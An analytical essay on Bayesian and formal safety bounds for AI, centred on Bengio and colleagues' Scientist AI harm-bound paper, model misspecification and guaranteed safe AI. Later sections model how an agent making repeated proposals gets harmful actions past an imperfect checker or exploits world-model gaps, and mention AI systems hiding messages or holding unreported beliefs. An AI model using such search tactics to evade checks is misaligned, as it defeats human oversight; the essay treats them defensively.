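An appendix to the paper makes the rarity argument geometrically. It treats the errors of Predictors in a loss band as vectors pointing in random directions, with one dimension per query. If 10,000 of a million queries are critical, they account for 1 per cent of the total squared error on average. The appendix's formula gives a probability below 10^−849 that they account for 2 per cent or more.

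This result depends heavily on the number of dimensions. If a network's errors really vary in only 100 independent directions, one of them harmful, the same formula gives a limit of just 0.82. According to the appendix, the estimate can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions where many networks have almost the same loss. The number of independent directions in a real network's errors has to be measured, and the paper reports no measurements.

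R_shell is also easy to underestimate because it is a share within a loss band. The theorem needs dangerous Predictors to be rare not only among all random networks but also among the few that happen to be about as accurate as a trained one. Bengio asked in the interview, "What evil can come from a randomly initialised neural net?" Very little can, because nearly all such networks are useless. But suppose one random network in 10^100 is about as accurate as a trained one, and half of those are dangerous. A developer sampling random networks would practically never find a dangerous one, yet R_shell would be at least 0.5. Bengio and colleagues recognise that they need dangerous Predictors to be rare within the band.

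The starting point of training may also be less cautious than the appendix suggests. The guardrail in the paper compares the log-odds of harm with and without an answer. If the network starts by giving a probability of one half in both cases, it estimates no increase, and the guardrail releases everything. The appendix argues that starting near one half should help because the network would have to move a long way before it rated harm as very unlikely. That would help a guardrail that blocked any answer with a high probability of harm. With the paper's guardrail, the network starts out underestimating the effect of every answer, and training has to correct this. It therefore matters that the paper requires training to give at least a minimum weight to the guardrail's own questions.

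### What training might favour

Even if dangerous Predictors start out rare, training could make them common. Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that rewards harm. Any increase in the dangerous share would have to come from an accidental link between danger and something training responds to, such as the size of a gradient or the curvature of the loss. The appendix replaces C_bad × R_shell with a more detailed limit for each band:

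share of dangerous Predictors ≤ exp(K + K_μ + log N − dΨ).

K measures how well the features that training responds to pick out dangerous Predictors, and K_μ measures how much initialisation favours those Predictors. N is the number of harmful error patterns. The last term, dΨ, is the geometric rarity, where d is roughly the number of possible queries. The bound is tiny if dΨ is much larger than the other terms combined. Bengio and colleagues expect K to grow only with the number of critical errors, which is far smaller than d, but they have not proved this.

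One reason for doubt is that planning may help a model predict. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the argument that the model that best predicts the data is likely to be a consequentialist, meaning a system that chooses outputs for their effects. Such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb. If that is right, training could favour goal-directed networks because they fit past data well, without ever rewarding them for changing the future.

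The paper accepts that training can favour dangerous Predictors indirectly, through ordinary qualities such as capability, but argues that a goal-directed Predictor would still have to misstate harm in many answers and that the loss penalises each misstatement. The size of the penalty depends on the choice of J, which the paper leaves open. As in the earlier example, the usual logarithmic loss barely penalises understating a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of a thousand. Ten thousand such errors among a billion equally weighted queries would raise the average loss by less than one ten-billionth. With a squared difference of logarithms, similar to the GFlowNet loss, each error would add about 48 to the loss on its query, and the average would rise by about 0.0005. The second kind of loss therefore makes a dangerous Predictor much easier to distinguish from the posterior.

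In the interview, recorded before the paper came out, Bengio made a stronger claim than the paper does. He called a harmful outcome "astronomically unlikely" and mentioned adding noise to training as one of the conditions for the guarantee. The paper lists the effect of added noise on C_bad as a question for future research.

### A simpler result in the limit

Readers who doubt that C_bad is small can fall back on a result in Appendix A that doesn't use it. As training continues, Q approaches Pₙ, so the guarded system approaches the one that the exact posterior would produce. If that system stays within A_safe, the trained system's risk ends up within A_safe too. (A query that lies exactly on the guardrail's threshold could be an exception, since an arbitrarily small error there decides whether the system releases the answer.)

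This baseline requires the convergence assumption and that the exact posterior is a safe guide. It doesn't require rarity or any claim about how training affects dangerous Predictors. But it applies only in the limit of unlimited training, and developers have to stop at some point. The main theorem applies at every training step, but its assumptions are harder to check.

| Claim | Status in the paper |
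|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| Q converges to the posterior on deployment queries | Assumed |
| Confident errors become rare | Proved from that convergence |
| Factual statements keep their intended meaning | Assumed, with supporting arguments |
| The dangerous share is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved if C_bad is finite |
| R_shell is small | Argued from the need for coordinated errors |
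| C_bad is small | Argued from the lack of a signal that rewards consequences |
| The exact posterior is a safe guide | Assumed, to be checked for each deployment |

### Tests and objections

Bengio and colleagues describe how an experiment could refute their claim. Researchers would train many Predictors from different random starts, then search for dangerous ones in narrow loss bands, especially the bands where training tends to end. Finding many in one band would show that R_shell is not small there. Researchers could also compare Predictors with similar losses to check whether gradients or other features available to training predict which ones are dangerous. If they do, training could be selecting for danger by accident.

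Finding no dangerous Predictors would prove much less. If 300 independent training runs produced none, that would show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate is below about one in 100. The definition of danger also refers to the exact posterior, which nobody can compute for a system of this size, so any experiment would have to use a substitute. Bengio and colleagues say that such tests can refute the claim that R_shell is small but can't certify it.

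The paper answers several other objections, including that a network may hold beliefs it doesn't report, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge. The Explainer must put its explanations into words, and the Predictor must give them consistent probabilities, so a false explanation should conflict with other answers. Bengio and colleagues concede that this is only a partial solution, because a network could still hold beliefs that never appear as statements.

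The accuracy argument covers only statements that are definitely true or false, which contested moral claims may not be. The training data would record "torture is wrong" as something a person said, so nothing guarantees that the Predictor will converge on moral truth, and people must still decide what counts as harm.

No detailed outside analysis of the theorem seems to have appeared by early December 2026. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a forum post about the wider proposal, predicts that a successful Scientist AI would have the same kinds of alignment failures as agentic systems, and that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons.

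### Agents and guardrails

The theorem covers a single Predictor whose answers pass through its own guardrail. It doesn't cover agents built with the Predictor, or several Predictors that interact. LawZero also excludes deliberate misuse and one-off honest mistakes. The analysis assumes that giving no answer is the cautious choice, which may be false for a system already flying an aircraft or treating a patient.

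Bengio wants to build agents from the same network by asking it which actions would probably achieve a user's goal without causing harm. He told 80,000 Hours that similar mathematics could provide guarantees for these agents, but the 2026 paper leaves them to future work.

The theorem also mostly doesn't apply to LawZero's first planned product, a guardrail for other companies' models. The paper doesn't analyse adversarial queries, which an agent under supervision might learn to find. Bengio said that fine-tuning an existing language model, as in the short-term plan, would also lose the mathematical guarantee. The rarity argument applies only to networks that start from random weights.

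## When the true process lies outside the model

A proved bound holds in a stated world model, and a posterior divides belief among a stated list of theories. Neither covers a process that the model or the list leaves out. The (1 − ε)ⁿ argument allows for such omissions, but only if someone can say how likely they are. Physicists had the same difficulty when they assessed whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth.

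### When the argument itself is flawed

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory, smashes atomic nuclei together. Some people worried that it might create a lump of strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the planet into more of itself. In 1999, physicists used cosmic rays to put an upper limit on the probability of this happening. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space, and any dangerous lumps they produced would eventually enter forming stars and destroy them. The physicists concluded from the observed rate of exploding stars that the probability of disaster was below two in a billion per year of operation.

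Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a figure like this is the probability of disaster given that the argument is sound. To get the probability of disaster itself, one must add the risk that remains if the argument is flawed:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. It looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a 0.001 chance of a serious flaw, and thinks that even then the catastrophe would have a probability of only 0.001. The total is

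10^−9 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10^−6,

a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so even a proof that the catastrophe was impossible would hardly lower it.

A 0.001 chance of a flaw is probably too low. One statistical study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. People also make mistakes in simple arithmetic. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, make dosing errors in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases. The RHIC analysis needed around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the risk the analysis reported.

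The argument did turn out to have a flaw. It treated the survival of the Earth and the stars as evidence of safety, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom published this objection in 2005, five years after the collider started running. Their corrected limit on the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden any danger in this case.

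Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in a calculation, in the model it uses and in the underlying theory. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They knew the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because of a gap in the underlying theory, since nobody yet knew about radioactive heating.

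A computer-checked proof guards only against calculation errors. If the theory, model and calculation each had a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, and those chances were independent, perfect checking of the calculation would reduce the chance of at least one error from about 0.3 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

A safety case can be stronger when it rests on several independent arguments. A 2008 safety study of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva first argued that any microscopic black holes would quickly decay. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth. If that argument also failed, the long lives of dense stars showed that such black holes would grow too slowly to matter. Each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails. Michelangelo Mangano,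 who co-wrote the study, later spoke of a probability below 10^−40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). A number that small adds nothing to a safety case, because the chance that it is wrong is much larger.

The weakest part of the formula is the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. The 0.001 in the example is a guess, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to use for the LHC. The assessor who was 99 per cent sure of the fitted model avoided such a guess by counting harm as certain whenever the model was wrong. This is safe, but it would rule out any activity whose acceptable risk is smaller than the probability that its model is wrong.

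### A coin that fits neither theory

Bayesian averaging allows for doubt about which theory is right, but only among theories with a prior above zero. In an appendix to their harm-bound paper, Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can happen when the true theory isn't one of them.

A coin is fair, but the assessor considers only two theories, in which it lands heads with probability 0.6 or 0.4. Each has a prior of one half. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and every tail divides them by 1.5. After any number of flips, the odds are therefore

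1.5^(heads − tails).

With a fair coin, the number of heads minus the number of tails is a random walk with no tendency to go up or down. It returns to zero infinitely often, but it also reaches every positive and negative integer, however large. The posterior therefore swings forever between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other.

The weight on each theory is also usually near one extreme. After 10,000 flips, the difference between heads and tails is typically about 100, which makes one theory's weight 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10^17, times the other's. There is roughly a 91 per cent chance that one of the two false theories has more than 99 per cent of the weight.

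Suppose heads means harm and a guardrail blocks the action when the probability of harm is above 0.45. The true probability is always 0.5, but the guardrail would block the action for long stretches and allow it for others, nearly always with high confidence. Using the worst plausible theory wouldn't help for long, because the 0.6 theory drops out of the plausible set whenever tails get far enough ahead.

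### What the posterior converges to

The coin is a special case because the two theories are equally far from the truth. Usually one theory is closer, and under certain conditions the posterior converges to it. The distance that matters is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the true process gives observation z the probability P(z) and a theory gives it Q(z), the divergence is

the sum over z of P(z) × log(P(z) ÷ Q(z)).

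A theory's divergence from the truth is the average amount of evidence per observation that favours the truth over the theory. If theory A has a divergence of 0.01 and theory B has one of 0.03, the logarithm of the odds for A against B grows by 0.02 per observation on average, so B's weight shrinks towards zero relative to A's, even though both theories are false. If the coin landed heads 50.1 per cent of the time, the 0.6 theory would be slightly closer to the truth and would eventually get nearly all the weight.

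For a discrete set of theories, *The Bayesian Way* (2025) lists three main conditions: every theory has a finite divergence, a single theory is closest, and every prior is above zero. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a similar result for much richer models.

The closest theory can still be badly wrong about harm. Suppose a machine has a dial that reads high half the time, and it explodes once in a million readings. Theory A has the right explosion rate but puts the chance of a high reading at 51 per cent. Theory B is right about the dial but puts the explosion rate at one in a billion. The dial error makes A's divergence about 34 times as large as B's, so the posterior converges to B and understates the danger by a factor of a thousand. B would typically be ahead by a million to one after about 70,000 readings, probably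 before the first explosion. An explosion would favour A by a factor of a thousand, but ordinary dial readings would soon outweigh it.

Estimates of rare extremes have a similar problem. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan explain in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013) that if all the theories are Gaussian bell curves, the one closest to the true process has the correct mean and standard deviation. Under that theory, a value at least six standard deviations from the mean has a probability of about two in a billion. Under other distributions with the same mean and standard deviation, the probability can be up to 1 in 36, which is 14 million times higher. Data from a distribution that extreme would obviously not follow a bell curve. The more realistic danger is a process that looks Gaussian in everyday data but has somewhat fatter tails, which a reasonable amount of data might not reveal.

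Sometimes the posterior doesn't concentrate on the closest theory. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) simulated data in which half the points were exactly zero and the rest varied randomly around zero. The best available theory, a flat line at zero, had a substantial prior probability. But all the theories wrongly assumed that the amount of noise was the same everywhere. As more data arrived, the posterior moved to formulas with more and more terms, which predicted badly.

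They got much better predictions by raising the likelihood to a power below 1, about 0.4 in one example, so that each observation counts for less. They note that it is an open question whether real data often cause this failure. For the fair coin, raising the likelihood to a fixed power would only delay the swings.

The stated uncertainty can be wrong even when the best estimate is right. When the model is misspecified, a 95 per cent Bayesian region may contain the true value at a rate arbitrarily far from 95 per cent, according to *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020). Suppose a faulty logger records every step of a device ten times. Someone who treats the copies as independent steps will still estimate the failure rate correctly on average, but with a long log the 95 per cent interval will contain the true rate only about 46 per cent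 of the time. The Clopper–Pearson limit, which uses no prior, would be wrong for the same reason.

### A device that changes after testing

So far, the ten-step device has kept the same failure rate. Suppose instead that the log of 3,000 steps is accurate and the rate really was 0.001, but something changes after the data were in. In 2 per cent of jobs, each step now fails with probability 0.2. One of these bad jobs does harm with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 0.893, so

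probability of harm = 0.98 × 0.00996 + 0.02 × 0.893 ≈ 0.0276.

This is higher than the fitted model's 0.00996, the Bayesian average of 0.0132 and the 95 per cent limit of 0.0255. Those calculations contain no errors, but they all depend on the assumption that future steps would resemble the recorded ones, and nobody could have known from the log that this would stop being true.

The worst plausible theory gave a limit of 0.049 and the confidence sequence gave 0.058, so both are high enough to cover this change. But they cover it only by accident, because their extra margin was meant to allow for chance variation in the log. If 6 per cent of jobs went bad instead of 2, the probability of harm would be about 0.063, above both limits.

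More data would help, but a Bayesian who considers only constant failure rates would still get the wrong answer. The overall failure rate is now 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.00498 per step, and with enough new data the posterior converges on that rate. It is the closest constant rate to the true process, but it implies harm in 4.9 per cent of jobs, when the true figure is 2.8 per cent. The estimate is too high because a constant rate spreads failures evenly over jobs, when they are actually concentrated in a few.

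The same theory underestimates the probability of a different kind of harm. Suppose a backup can absorb one failure per job, so that harm requires at least two. The theory then gives a probability of 0.0011, but the true probability is 0.0125, more than eleven times as high. A posterior can therefore overestimate the probability of one harm and greatly underestimate that of another, and knowing that it has found the closest theory isn't enough to determine which harm it underestimates.

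Monitoring could catch the change, but it prevents harm only if the first signs of trouble are harmless. An engineer might set an alarm for any job with two or more failures, which would happen only once in about 22,000 jobs under the fitted model. The alarm would sound about 80 jobs after the change, on average. Without the backup, the device would have done harm about twice by then.

### Two learned models

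Proving a bound clearly differs from estimating a probability when the model is fully specified. The difference is harder to see when engineers learn the world model from data and then prove something about it. Their theorem and a Bayesian estimate could both rest on the same records, and an unrecorded change would make both unreliable.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that the reasoning behind the Bayesian harm bound is circular, because checking realizability requires an adequate model of the world, and the bound was supposed to settle whether the system has one. The note doesn't discuss guaranteed safe AI in detail, but the objection applies there too, because the definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to safety, and a verifier can't check that using the model alone.

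The Bayesian bound can still offer an approximate guarantee when the true theory is missing, although the note claims it cannot. Suppose one theory on the list is always within total variation distance ε of the true process, both for the next observation and for harm. Over n observations, the two can differ by at most nε in the probability they give to any event. If α is small enough for that theory's prior, the theory therefore stays plausible with probability at least 1 − δ − nε, and while it does, the limit on harm is at most ε too low. With ε = 0.00001 and n = 1,000, the confidence falls by one percentage point. The guarantee weakens gradually, but someone must still show that a close enough theory is on the list.

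Critics of formal verification for AI object more broadly that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world (Andrew Dickson, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, 2024). NASA engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the check didn't cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

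Dickson expects accurate physical modeling to be out of reach for the threats that matter most. Predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Faster theorem proving doesn't directly solve this problem, because the missing part is knowledge of biology.

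Dickson thinks it would be much more reasonable to use formal models for rough estimates of failure rates. But the definition of guaranteed safe AI already accepts estimates that converge, and Dalrymple and colleagues never promised a failure rate of zero in the real world. Dickson's criticism is stronger against the hope of proving safety in open environments than against limited claims about a well-understood machine.

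*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers the virus example by arguing that, to show a virus is harmless, it would be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. This would mean checking each of them against each protein on the cell's surface, without having to predict how ill the virus would make someone. The check would err on the side of safety by also rejecting some useful gene therapies. It wouldn't cover other routes to harm, though. Dickson mentions that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a dangerous sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

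### What a proof still adds

Even with a learned model, a proof covers every case the model allows. Sampling from the neural network that had missed theory C would almost certainly not have revealed the gap, but a proof that covers a set of theories containing C can't miss it. The proof's conclusion can still be wrong if the set itself is wrong. A sampled estimate can be wrong for that reason or because it misses a theory in the set.

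A proof also needs stated premises. Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by pointing out that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. A regulator can then challenge them. This advantage shrinks when the model is a neural network with millions of weights, since nobody can read it as a list of assumptions. The advantage is also not unique to proofs, because Scientist AI is meant to put its theories into words too.

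They add that an AI system that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that people could extract such a model from the system, understand it and check it.

The most useful difference may be that engineers can choose the direction of the error. A model is a sound overapproximation if it allows everything the real system can do, and perhaps more. Adding possibilities to such a model can only raise the worst-case probability of harm. With the device, an engineer could allow for up to 3 per cent of jobs going wrong in any way at all, and count all of them as harmful. The bound becomes

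0.03 + 0.97 × 0.0255 ≈ 0.055.

This covers the change that raised the true figure to 0.0276, and nobody has to predict how the bad jobs would fail. A Bayesian could also add a theory about bad jobs, but would have to give it a weight, and the average could still be too low. The log contains no evidence for the engineer's 3 per cent either. If 10 per cent of jobs went bad in the same way, the probability of harm would be about 0.098 and the bound would be wrong.

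### An agent that keeps trying

Errors in a model or an estimator matter more when an AI agent is searching for actions that will pass a check, as Bengio and colleagues warned. Suppose an estimator correctly rejects harmful actions 99 per cent of the time. An agent that proposes 1,000 harmful actions, with independent errors on each, gets at least one past it with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99996.

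About 69 attempts are enough for an even chance. An agent that intends no harm could get the same result by trying whatever earns most, if the harmful actions are also the most profitable.

The calculation assumes that the estimator's judgements of different attempts are independent. If the estimator makes the same judgement about every variant of an action, repeated attempts gain little. An agent that learns from each refusal could do better than random attempts. Limiting the number of attempts is a simple defence. If the system shuts the agent down after ten refusals, the chance that one of its harmful proposals gets through is below 10 per cent.

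If an action's probability of harm in the model is above the threshold, a correct checker will reject every attempt to prove that it is below. When a proof is required, a million attempts are therefore no more likely to succeed than one.

If the model is wrong, however, some harmful actions have valid proofs of safety. Suppose one in 10,000 certified actions is harmful. If an agent can search through 10,000 of them, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is harmful, and an agent that knows something about the world that is missing from the model might pick it out. When a proof is required, the search can therefore exploit errors in the model rather than errors in the estimate.

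The same reply to critics suggests a way to limit this choice, although the method was meant to stop an AI system from hiding messages in its answers. The system would have to prove that its solution was the only correct one, and could then only give it or decline to answer. A weaker rule would cap the number of solutions it could choose from. With ten certified actions available instead of 10,000, the chance that any of them is harmful falls to about 0.1 per cent.

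### Sets of probabilities

When a model doesn't include the true process, the usual theoretical answer is to stop requiring a single probability. Imprecise probability represents uncertainty as a set of distributions and reports the lowest and highest probabilities in the set. Interval models are one example. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that grew out of AI alignment research, extends the idea to learning. Each hypothesis is a set of distributions, so it can describe one part of the world and leave the rest open. The learner then plans for the worst case that the hypothesis allows. The true process doesn't need its own hypothesis, as long as it lies inside one of the sets. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends either approach for world models.

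In the fair coin example, the assessor could replace the two biased theories with a single one in which the probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6 at each flip and may change from flip to flip. The fair coin fits this theory, and the confident swings disappear because the highest probability of heads is always 0.6. But this limit never gets closer to 0.5, however many flips the assessor sees, and a coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time would still be outside the set.

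As with the walker, a wider set gives a weaker bound. Allowing for any behaviour in 3 per cent of jobs added about 0.03 to the device's bound. If the target were one in a billion, the allowance would have to be smaller than one job in a billion, and an engineer would need a very good reason to believe that so small an allowance was enough. A commenter on the same post called it "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible. According to the post, the approach is expected to suit domains that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains, but not chatbots.

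Combining wide sets with Bayesian updating creates a further problem. Suppose two theories have equal priors, and one implies that an action is safe while the other implies that it is dangerous. An instrument has a million possible readings, and each reading has a probability of one in a million under both theories. Whatever the reading, the posterior for each theory should stay at one half.

Moving that one-millionth of probability from the observed reading to another changes the dangerous theory by a total variation distance of only one in a million. But the observed reading then has a probability of zero under that theory, so the theory's posterior drops to zero. Changing the safe theory in the same way would instead raise the dangerous theory's posterior to 1. A cautious assessor who included every theory within that distance would therefore learn only that the probability of danger was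 between 0 and 1.

Owhadi and colleagues proved more generally that arbitrarily small changes to a model and prior can produce almost any conclusion from sufficiently precise data. They describe learning and robustness as conflicting requirements. The problem disappears when there are only a few possible observations, each with a probability much larger than the changes allowed. Interval models with a modest number of states meet this condition, but someone has to choose those states first and may leave out whatever later causes the harm.
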